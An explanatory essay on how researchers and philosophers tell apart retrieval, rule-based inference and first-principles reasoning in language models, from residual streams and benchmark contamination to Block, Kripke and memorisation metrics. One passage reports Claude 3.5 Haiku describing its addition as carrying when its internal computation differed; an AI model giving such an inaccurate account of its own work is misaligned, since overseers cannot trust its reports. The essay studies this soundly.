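# Telling retrieval, inference and reasoning apart in AI systems

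## What retrieval, inference and reasoning mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and it can then answer many questions correctly. The model may reach a correct answer by reproducing one it stored during training, applying a general rule to the case in the question, or deriving the answer from more basic premises. The wording of the answer can be the same in each case, so researchers have had to devise tests to find out which of these happened.

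A person can answer 36 + 59 by retrieval or by rule-based inference. Retrieval, or recall, means producing an answer that was stored, whole or nearly whole, during training. Someone who remembers seeing this sum written down with its answer can reply 95 without doing any arithmetic. Rule-based inference means applying a general rule, already known or given in the question, to a particular case. Most people would use the carrying rule they learned at school. Six and nine make fifteen, so they write 5 and carry 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make nine, so the answer is 95.

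A person who had never heard of carrying could still get there from what counting and addition are. Two statements fix the meaning of addition for whole numbers, if S(b) stands for the number that comes right after b:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Using the second line 59 times and then the first line once reduces 36 + 59 to counting up 59 steps from 36, which ends at 95. The carrying rule also follows from these premises. They imply that the order and grouping of numbers don't change a sum, so 3 tens and 6 ones plus 5 tens and 9 ones make 8 tens and 15 ones. Fifteen ones are 1 ten and 5 ones, so the total is 9 tens and 5 ones. Both are examples of first-principles reasoning, which means deriving an answer, or the rule needed for it, from more basic premises when no ready rule is known.

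The answer 95 is consistent with all three. Asking for more sums of the same size doesn't show which one the model used, because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and a large model can store the answers to all of them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a memorised addition table and the school method as two possible explanations of how the company's model Claude adds, but its researchers looked inside the model and found a procedure that matches neither.

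One of these processes can also contain another. Carrying requires the fact that 6 + 9 = 15, which most adults remember, so applying a rule usually involves some retrieval. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, point out that a model may remember both its inference rules and the axioms beneath them from training. A model could even recall the derivation above from a textbook and only appear to reason from first principles.

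### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The computation is arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable coefficients, called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the model existing text and adjust the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

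A model trained this way can lower its error equally well by storing an answer or by computing it. Where the training text contains "36 + 59 =" followed by 95, for example, the model can store the pair or work out the sum. Whatever it keeps from training is mixed together in its weights, with no separate list of facts that an investigator could search.

Nearly all the models at issue here are transformers, a design that stacks many layers on top of each other. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the parts communicate. At every token position there is a running vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each block reads from it and adds its own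 result back in. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this, leaving out some technical details, as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention block and the MLP of that layer contribute. With "36 + 59 =" as input, the answer has to come out at the position of the equals sign. Attention must therefore bring information about 36 and 59 to that position, and the MLPs there can work on it. Because everything passes through the residual stream, researchers can read it halfway up the stack, or change it and watch what happens to the answer.

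A model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do per token. It can get around this limit by writing intermediate results into the text, where later passes can use them. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. For the sum, it might be "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", followed by the answer.

Developers get long chains of thought out of a model by training it further, mostly with reinforcement learning or distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed account of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each question. For a mathematics problem, a program checks whether the final answer is right and whether the response keeps to the required format, and gives each response a reward rᵢ. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to how it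 did against its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Nobody grades the steps in this kind of further training. The accuracy of a version that had no other further training rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) defines distillation as training a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek made several students this way from existing Qwen and Llama models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples from the R1 project, and DeepSeek reported that its students did better than small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

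Neither reinforcement learning nor distillation rules out recall. Rewarding the final answer rewards a remembered answer as well as a derived one, and a student model that copies finished solutions sees each question with its answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, compared models trained by the two methods. They planted wrong answers in the models' weights through extra training, and separately inserted misleading hints into the chain of thought. Both interventions changed final answers, and did so more often in distilled models than in those trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that distilled models rely more on stored answers. That may be right, but the distilled models were also misled more often by the hints, which act through the written reasoning, so some of the gap could just mean that these models are easier to mislead by any route.

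### Retrieval from the weights and looking things up

"Retrieval" also commonly means fetching a document or web page and putting its text in front of the model. "Memory" is ambiguous too. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the use of the word for quite different mechanisms. It covers only memory within the model and leaves out systems that manage memory from outside or through the prompt. The terms "closed-book" and "open-book", borrowed from school exams, are more familiar. In a closed-book test the model can draw only on its weights, and in an open-book test the prompt includes a text with the needed information.

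Retrieval from the weights is the subject here. If a user pastes in an addition table and the model copies 95 from it, the model has looked the answer up. If the model sends the sum to a calculator, the calculator computes the answer. Both cases are fairly easy to identify, since the table is in the prompt and the software can log the call to the calculator, but an answer from the weights leaves no such record.

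A model given a text may still answer from information already in its weights. *MemoReason* (2026) tests for this with pairs of questions that need the same steps, one about well-known real entities and the other about invented ones. If models skipped the steps and recalled a stored response, they should do well on the real entities and badly on the invented ones. The study concludes that such direct recall is not the main way memory distorts recent models' reasoning, though subtler influences remain possible.

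Reasoning can also help a model retrieve facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examined models with search switched off and found that written reasoning helped them produce facts held in their weights. It proposes that writing down related facts makes the wanted one easier to reach, much as thinking of a colleague's office may bring back the colleague's name. So a long chain of thought is not in itself a sign that the model inferred anything, because it may be a way of remembering.

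### Why the difference matters in practice

The most direct reason to ask whether a model is retrieving or reasoning is to predict how it will handle unfamiliar cases. A stored answer to 36 + 59 doesn't help with 36 + 58, while the carrying rule works for numbers of any length. Chess is a harder test, because its rules stay the same however odd the position. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and colleagues (2026) gave models positions that ranged from very common to entirely new. Every model's rate of illegal moves rose sharply as positions became less familiar, and in the least familiar ones, models without extended reasoning played no better than chance. Newer models improved, but more slowly on the unfamiliar positions. Good play in common openings was therefore a poor guide to whether a model could apply the rules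 everywhere.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions or answers can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score by recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found a case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. After answering one programming problem from the benchmark HumanEval, the model wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

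The study then recomputed the scores of four models, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. Its GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17. These corrections are deliberately severe. A model can hold the answer to a problem and also be able to solve it, so we can't tell from the score how many of those 74 points ERNIE could have earned on fresh questions. Two of the other models lost only about a point and a half each, which shows that a high average is possible without much leakage of this kind.

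The problem also affects the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a benchmark the industry had relied on to track progress in programming. The company had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce, for at least some tasks, either the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem text.

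People often decide whether to trust an answer by reading the explanation that comes with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at the sum 95. It replied that it had added the ones and carried the 1, but their analysis of its internal computation had found a different procedure. The explanation was still correct arithmetic, and a reader could use it to check that 95 is right. However, it would be a bad basis for predicting the model's mistakes, which come from the procedure it actually uses.

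### The two boundaries

The model recalled 95 if it had the answer stored, and inferred it if it computed the answer by applying carrying as a ready-made rule. It reasoned from first principles if it derived what it needed from something more basic.

Adding in a different base can help distinguish applying a learned rule from deriving a new one. In base twelve the left-hand digit counts twelves instead of tens, so 36 + 59 is 93, because 6 + 9 makes one twelve and three. A solver who knows only the rule "carry at ten" will write 95, while one who understands why people carry at ten can work out that base twelve requires carrying at twelve. But a correct 93 would not prove that a model derived anything, because many textbooks give the carrying rule for every base and the model may have learned it from them. To show that the model reasoned from first principles, an investigator has to make a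 credible case that no ready rule was available, which is difficult when the model was trained on much of the internet.

Most studies test only the boundary between recall and inference. Hong and colleagues sort questions into a memory group, such as the capital of the USA, and a reasoning group, such as (5 + 2) × 3. Anybody who knows the school rules can answer the arithmetic question without deriving anything. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval from reasoning by the amount of intermediate work. It defines retrieval as bringing up information with little or no change, and reasoning as combining or transforming information through steps such as calculation and comparison. It treats the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need some of each. Adding by carrying and adding by counting up from the definition of addition would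 both fall at the reasoning end.

Adding more categories does not necessarily separate applying a rule from deriving one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, comprehension and reasoning. It uses "memorisation" to mean reproducing a sequence of tokens almost exactly, while "comprehension" covers answers that stay correct when the question is reworded, because the model has learned which words go together. The extra distinction is therefore only between rigid and flexible use of what the model learned in training.

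Merullo and colleagues describe a spectrum from reciting long passages word for word to reasoning "de novo", with facts and arithmetic somewhere in between. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that someone who grasps a principle no longer has to rely on memorised cases, and distinguishes "crystallized" from "fluid" understanding of principles. Psychologists use "crystallized" for what a person has already learned and "fluid" for what the person can do with a new kind of problem. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether either boundary is sharp. But an experiment that finds "reasoning" in Hong's or Wang's sense has, at best, ruled out a stored answer, and the model may still have been applying a stored rule.

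## Whether the three can be defined apart

The simplest way to define reasoning is by what a system can do. On this definition, a model that gives sensible answers to whatever anyone asks is reasoning, however it arrives at them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that the definition is wrong.

### A machine that only looks things up

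Block imagines a team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which at least one of them talks sense throughout, and store the list in a machine. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. When a judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence of that conversation. The judge replies, and the machine searches for conversations that start with those three sentences. It can continue like this for an hour on any subject. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its clever remarks in advance.

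Block thought a machine could be intelligent without working the way people do. If Martians talked and wrote as well as we do but processed information quite differently, it would be absurd to call them unintelligent. Block's machine fails because all it does is read from a list. So the fact that Claude adds 36 and 59 in an odd way wouldn't by itself count against Claude.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. To show the scale involved, he starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's talk. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. A defender of the definition could add that an intelligent system must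 avoid this explosive growth. Block points out that the definition would then include a condition on what happens inside the system, which concedes his argument.

When a model's storage is limited, its behaviour can rule out some processes, but it doesn't define them. A model could store every sum of two numbers below 100, but a table for numbers of up to ten digits would have 10²⁰ entries, far more than any model has weights. A model that gets random ten-digit sums right without a calculator therefore can't be reading whole answers from a table, but this doesn't show what it does instead. Block mentions a smaller machine that combines a small stock of conversations with a set of tricks, and a model might likewise combine stored sums of single digits with shortcuts that usually work.

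The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation help to show how retrieval, inference and reasoning could be defined apart. As Kelly explains in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. An addition table, the carrying rule and counting up from the definition of addition all solve the same problem, and each could be carried out on a chip or on paper. They differ in what the system stores and how it uses it, so a definition that separates them has to refer to the algorithmic level.

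### Fitting a rule and following it

Suppose, then, that we try to say which procedure a system uses. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a difficulty about this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke sharpened it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and invents an alternative to addition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

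x quus y = 5, otherwise

Everything this person has done fits "quus" as well as it fits addition. The two rules give different answers only on new cases such as 36 and 59, where addition gives 95 and quus gives 5. The example is contrived, but any finite record fits infinitely many rules that disagree about the next case. A model with a perfect score on sums of up to twelve digits may have learned addition, or something that fails at thirteen digits.

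Looking inside a system narrows the candidate rules, because a mechanism with a special exception at 57 differs from one without it. Kripke didn't think this settled which rule was being followed, because any physical mechanism is finite and can break down, and we can't call an output a malfunction until we have decided which rule the mechanism was meant to follow. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, agrees that following a rule can't simply consist in being disposed to behave in a certain way. Our dispositions are finite while the rule covers infinitely many cases, and the rule is supposed to explain why we have those dispositions. Researchers studying language models can answer a narrower question than Kripke's. To predict what a model will do with thirteen digits, they need to know its actual mechanism, including its faults, but they don't have to decide what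 it ought to do. If they then say "the model uses the carrying rule", they may be simplifying what the mechanism does.

A system can also fit a rule perfectly without using it. *Similarity and rules*, by the psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998), contrasts planets, which move as Newton's laws predict without knowing them, with motorists, who obey traffic regulations because they know them. On their account, a system follows a rule only if it contains a representation of the rule and that representation affects its behaviour.

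This requirement can't hold for every rule, as Lewis Carroll had shown a century earlier. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the two characters discuss a step from Euclid:

(A) Two things that equal a third are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.

(Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but won't accept the conclusion Z until Achilles adds a premise, (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It accepts C, then asks for (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the demands continue in the same way. Adding the rule of inference to the premises never produces the conclusion, because the longer list also needs a rule. At some point the reasoner has to go from the premises to Z without adding another premise.

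The same applies to a language model. A user can put "in base twelve, carry at twelve" in the prompt, and the model may repeat it in its chain of thought, but that only adds lines to Achilles's notebook. Something in the weights has to apply the rule to 6 and 9. Hahn and Chater accept a similar consequence for older programs that work through lists of if-then rules. Such a program follows the rules on its list, but the principle that lets it draw a conclusion from them is part of how it runs. Even a derivation from first principles therefore rests on steps that the system takes without deriving them.

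### Whether inference needs a reasoner

Carroll's story doesn't explain what distinguishes inference from mere association, in which one thought sets off another. Boghossian gives the example of a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. He hasn't inferred anything, because he doesn't take the first thought to support the second. Boghossian calls the general requirement the Taking Condition. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason.

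The condition explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but no ordinary person could infer it from them in one step, because nobody can see that the axioms support it without the long proof. This suggests a demanding standard for first-principles reasoning, under which the reasoner must reach the theorem from the axioms by steps small enough to recognise as sound.

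But it is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like another premise, and the Tortoise's regress starts again. Requiring such a belief also seems too demanding for children. A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks his friend wouldn't have left it where he was hiding, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. That is surely an inference, even if the boy has no concept of a premise.

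Boghossian also considers whether taking the premises to support the conclusion could consist in following a rule of inference. But following a rule requires working out what it demands in the present case, which looks like another inference. In 2012 he saw no better option than to treat rule-following as basic, with no further analysis. He is more hopeful in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018), where he thinks that in simple cases we have a direct impression that the premises support the conclusion. This impression can guide our thinking without a further inference, much as a tennis player's general plan to return balls on the left with a backhand guides each stroke.

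Other philosophers would rather give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious mechanisms couldn't satisfy it, but concludes that we should drop it. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* (2023) that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Broome (2012) points to practical reasoning. Someone who intends an end, and therefore comes to intend the means, is reasoning, but plainly not because "I will achieve the end" supports "I will take the means". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, keep a weaker version of the condition. They think that the core of inference is a transition between sentence-like representations, guided by rules built into the system's architecture, and that this already amounts to an implicit kind of taking.

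Boghossian's 2018 essay holds that machines cannot infer, because inferring is something for which we can hold the thinker responsible, and when a machine goes wrong we blame its designers or users. If so, no language model has ever inferred anything, whether it looks up the answer to 36 + 59 in a table or works it out by carrying. That may be right about responsibility, but it does not distinguish the two procedures, even though only carrying also helps with 36 + 58.

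Boghossian allows that what people call inference in animals and machines may fit a less demanding notion, a transition that depends on the content of the states involved. This is close to what experiments on language models can test, but it is too broad, because the depressive's association also depends on content. He notes in an earlier paper that people who can infer from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" that the streets are wet can do the same with exotic kinds of space-time about which they know almost nothing. The depressive's habit doesn't carry over to other subjects like this. We can test whether a model makes the same kind of step whatever the premises are about, without settling whether it takes the premises to support the conclusion.

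### Rules and similarity

Psychologists have had a related argument about whether people classify new things by applying rules or by comparing them with remembered examples. People who say that language models do "pattern matching" often mean the second process, in which a model answers by similarity to earlier cases.

Consider an animal that is large, brown and furry and barks. One person may call it a dog by the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog". Another may call it a dog because, of all the animals they remember, it is most like one they know to be a dog. Hahn and Chater find two differences. The rule either applies or doesn't, whereas similarity comes in degrees. The rule also leaves out most of the detail, such as size and colour, whereas the remembered dog is as detailed as the new animal. Combining the two differences gives four possibilities:

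| | Stored item as detailed as the new case | Stored item more abstract |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact match required** | Memory bank | Rule |
| **Partial match enough** | Similarity to examples | Similarity to a list of typical features |

The memory bank corresponds to retrieval. Like Block's machine, it responds only to cases it already contains. The table has no separate cell for first-principles reasoning because it covers how a system uses what it has stored, not where a rule came from.

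One worry about the whole distinction is that either process can mimic the other. Given any rule R, one can define a measure of dissimilarity D between two things x and y:

D(x, y) = 0, if R(x) = R(y)

D(x, y) = 1, otherwise

Sorting things by this measure gives exactly the same results as applying the rule. Hahn and Chater reply that D isn't similarity in any ordinary sense, since it has no degrees and ignores every shared property except how the rule classifies things. Less contrived cases are harder to dismiss. One experiment they cite used the rule that an animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features (long legs, an angular body and spots). Comparing animals with a typical builder can give the same results, and so can a small neural network. Hahn and Chater still regard these as different processes, because they can differ in how the system learns, how easily it can be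 modified and how well it copes with noise.

Most of the usual experiments are better at refuting one theory than at establishing the other. In one kind of study, people learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape. When they then see a shape larger than any in training, they press for longer than they ever have before. This is strong evidence that they aren't just copying their response to the most similar example. But it doesn't establish that they use a rule, because a network with a single input and a single output would do the same. Tests of language models on unfamiliar problems have the same limitation. Success can rule out recall of the answer, but several other processes could still explain it.

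Hahn and Chater put standard neural networks in neither category. These networks learn by back-propagation, a method of adjusting weights that developers also use for language models. In Hahn and Chater's view, such a network transforms its input by passing it through the weights, without comparing it with a stored rule or example. One of their reasons was that networks don't store past inputs, which is hard to maintain for a language model that can write out a benchmark's problems and solutions, including a spelling mistake. Still, their conclusion is a useful warning that a model may neither look up an answer nor apply anything we would recognise as a rule.

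Others doubt that rules and similarity are different in kind. *The rules versus similarity distinction* (2005) treats a rule as a comparison in which only one or a few properties count, so that rules and overall similarity are two ends of a continuum. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objects that this defines a process by a consequence that used to be evidence for it. The same objection applies to defining reasoning in a language model as good performance on new problems. Such performance is evidence of reasoning, and using it as the definition would bring back the view that Block attacked.

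Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), suggests that rules and similarity are two appearances of a single process. Learners consider many hypotheses about what a concept covers and weigh them by Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If they know only that 16 belongs to an unknown set of numbers, many hypotheses remain plausible, and their guesses favour numbers that resemble 16 in various ways. Once they learn that 8, 2 and 64 also belong, "powers of two" becomes the most probable hypothesis, and they seem to be using a rule. This account is at Marr's computational level, and Tenenbaum accepts that the distinction may still be useful at the algorithmic level, where it matters whether a mind or a model stores examples or rules.

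### The past-tense debate

English verbs are a test of whether rules and memory need separate mechanisms. Speakers add "-ed" to verbs they have never met but have to learn "went" as an individual word, which suggests that they have a rule and a list of exceptions. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that had neither. It used the same layer of adjustable connections for every verb, converting a code for the verb's sound into a code for the sound of its past tense. After training on 420 verbs, it handled both regular and irregular ones and gave many unfamiliar verbs a correct regular ending. During training it went through a phase of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do when they say "goed".

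In a long critique published in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attributed the childlike phase to the order of training. Rumelhart and McClelland had first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others at once, most of them regular. Pinker and Prince also noted that some of the network's answers to new verbs were bizarre, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because the network worked only from sound, it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung". Pinker and Prince argued that people use a mental rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones.

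Their criticisms exposed serious flaws in that particular network, but they don't rule out one set of weights handling both regularities and exceptions, as today's language models do. The two may still rely on different mechanisms, because training may have produced separate parts within the same weights. The verbs also don't divide neatly into regular and irregular. "Sing", "ring" and "drink" have similar past tenses, so even the exceptions have patterns that a system could learn by similarity.

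Evidence from brain damage seems to support separate mechanisms. Some patients can no longer read words with exceptional spellings but can still read regular ones, while others lose the general rules that connect spelling to sound. Psychologists have taken this as evidence that reading involves rules, but Hahn and Chater warn that this conclusion may overinterpret the data.

### Whether models only imitate reasoning

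A more sceptical view is that language models merely reproduce the way reasoning looks in writing. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend this view for abduction, or reasoning from an effect to its likely cause. In their example, a user asks a language model why a car won't start on a cold morning. The answer mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, and gives the battery as the likelier cause. It sounds like a mechanic's answer, but Floridi and colleagues say that the model is only producing probable sentences after training on many such explanations. They describe such models as stochastic, or governed by chance, at the core and abductive on the surface.

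They suspect that a model that outperforms people on a reasoning test has seen many similar problems and would fail if the format changed. Experiments can confirm this prediction for one model and refute it for another. They also write that a language model "proves nothing". Since then, in 2026, AI systems have produced proofs of open mathematical problems, and proof-checking software has verified some of them. A model can't have recalled a whole proof that nobody had written before, although it may have built the proof from familiar techniques.

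Their argument is weakest where it infers that a model isn't reasoning because it is stochastic. Chance comes in when the software picks a token from the probabilities the model has computed. A model that worked out 36 + 59 by carrying, and therefore gave 95 a probability of 99%, would still be sampling from a learned distribution. Floridi and colleagues themselves observe that whether a process is stochastic can depend on how one describes it. They imagine a man who wears a suit only on the days when his morning coin toss comes up heads, and always on those days. His clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin, but they can be predicted fully from the toss.

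Kelly makes a similar reply to people who call language models pattern-matching engines, meaning that they learn statistical regularities in text and use them to continue it. Kelly accepts this as a description of what developers train the models to do, but argues that it explains almost nothing about the procedures that training produces, just as calling a river "gravity acting on water" doesn't explain its course. Kelly's evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Researchers have worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Twenty-six attention heads, which are components of the attention blocks, work in seven groups to produce "Mary". Kelly concludes that the model has a reusable procedure rather than a list of sentence templates.

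This is a good answer to the claim that models contain only stored word associations. It is much weaker evidence of first-principles reasoning, since a simple rule is enough to pick out the person mentioned only once. Kelly also warns that researchers have explained particular behaviours of particular models without showing how the pieces add up to the whole. Kelly doesn't think language models can trace a claim back to the evidence for it as a human reasoner can, and Floridi's view is similar.

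### Recall within inference and inference within derivation

Even if we knew a model's procedure exactly, one label might not fit all of it. Counting up from 36 to 95 derives the answer from the two statements that define addition. Each of the sixty steps applies one of these statements to a particular case, which is rule-based inference. But each step also requires knowing the statement itself and facts such as that 80 comes after 79, which come from memory unless the question supplies them. Recall can also involve some processing. A model that has stored "36 + 59 = 95" can use it to answer "What is 59 more than 36?" only if it connects the two wordings.

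Asking whether a model recalled or reasoned therefore makes little sense unless we say what it is supposed to have recalled. When a model reaches 95 by adding with carrying, we can ask whether it had stored 6 + 9 = 15, the carrying rule, or the answer 95 itself, and whether its answer depended on each of these. For each item, recall and inference can be quite distinct, even though the whole answer involves both.

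A model may sometimes reach an answer by more than one route at once. A stored 95 and a calculated 95 could both enter the residual stream and push the model towards the same output. If a researcher disabled one of them, the other might still be enough to produce the answer. It would then make more sense to ask how much each contributed, which is a matter of degree. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* describes a different spectrum, based on the amount of intermediate work. A model could do a long calculation and still get its final answer mostly from memory.

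The boundary between rule-based inference and first-principles reasoning depends on what the reasoner already knew. Suppose a student reasons from first principles on Monday to work out why base twelve requires carrying at twelve. When the student uses that result to add two numbers on Tuesday, they are applying a known rule. For a language model, prior knowledge means what it kept from its training data.

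## Definitions that can be measured

Nobody can list what a large model kept from its training data, so researchers use measurable substitutes. They check whether a model can repeat a training passage, whether its answer depends on one training example, whether its weights could store all the answers, or how much of the preceding text each new token depends on. These checks often lead to different conclusions about the same answer.

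### Repeating a passage word for word

The simplest check is to give a model the start of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues with the original words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if some string p of k tokens comes directly before s in the training data, and the model produces s when prompted with p using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the digits are extractable with four words of context.

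This definition counts every successful continuation as retrieval. Studies often ask for 25 to 50 tokens, and a model is very unlikely to get that many right by luck. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls memorisation the simplest explanation when a model correctly continues a passage known to be in its training data. But some passages are easy to predict, so a model can continue them correctly without having memorised them.

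In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier label an extractable passage "Guess" if a model could continue it correctly without having seen it, and "Recall" otherwise. Their examples come from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. One "Guess" passage is computer code that draws arrows from R23 to Y3, from R24 to Y4 and so on, which a model can continue by picking up the numbering. One "Recall" passage is a piece of news commentary that occurs 783 times in the data.

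To see whether the two groups differ inside the model, they trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages using only the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one. The networks scored at least 89% in every category on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The attention weights therefore differ clearly between the groups, but this may be partly due to the texts themselves. The rule for "Guess" selects repetitive passages, and repetition can produce a distinctive pattern in the attention weights whether or not the model has stored the text.

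A passage can also be predictable because its ending is common everywhere. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use the prompt "The murder was committed by" and the continuation "John Doe". By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a continuation s after a prompt p is

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p)

The probability of a string s after a prompt p, P(s | p), can be high simply because s has a high overall probability, P(s), as a common placeholder name like "John Doe" does. The measure therefore divides P(s | p) by P(s), which is estimated by averaging the probability of s over 5,000 random prompts from the training data. If a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.2 after a prompt about a murder and 0.05 after an average prompt, the ratio is only 4. A serial number with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0001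 would have a ratio of 2,000, which suggests that the model stored it together with its prompt.

In the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the extractable passages had ratios too low to count as memorised. The share was about 40% even in a set where each passage occurs only once in the training data. The exact shares depend on a threshold, which the researchers set using phrases known to be easy to predict.

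The model may have stored some of the passages that failed. The 90% comes from four-token endings that are names, such as "United States of America". A model can produce this name after many different prompts, but it still learned the name from its training text. A low ratio shows that the model didn't need this particular prompt, but it could still have recalled the name.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the 50-token training passages whose second half it could complete, deleted every exact copy and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages. The remaining data contained near-copies of every one of these that they looked up. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, about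 1% of the passages could still be completed, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The model had mostly pieced the surviving passages together from near-copies, and none of them looked like creative generalisation. This is much closer to recall than to reasoning. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts and created as many as 2,000 damaged versions of each, for instance by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. Even a small model given extra training on these versions could write out the original, which had never appeared intact in the training data.

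Extractability also misses text that a model has stored if the tester uses the wrong prompt. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but gave 799 digits when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". Requiring the exact wording causes further misses. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the exact wording of one line from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of 0, while versions within five small edits had a combined probability of 0.82. The most likely version only left out a full stop. So, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, failing to extract a passage isn't evidence that it was absent from the training data.

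### Leaving an example out

A second definition asks whether the model would have got an example right without training on it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced it for programs that attach labels to data, such as "bird" to a photograph. For an example x,

mem(x) = (accuracy on x when the training set includes x) − (accuracy on x when it does not)

The accuracies are averages over many training runs, because training involves chance. Suppose models trained with x get it right 90% of the time and models trained without it 30% of the time. Its score is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorised if its score is above some fixed value such as 0.5, so x counts. The numbered arrows would not count, because a model that had never seen that code would do just as well on it, so their score would be close to 0.

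An example with a high memorisation score can still help a program with new cases. Feldman argues that when data contain many rare types, a learner has to memorise single examples to do well on new ones. A program that has seen only one photograph of an unusual bird can't work out the bird's label from the other photographs, but if it memorises that one, it may recognise the next bird of that kind.

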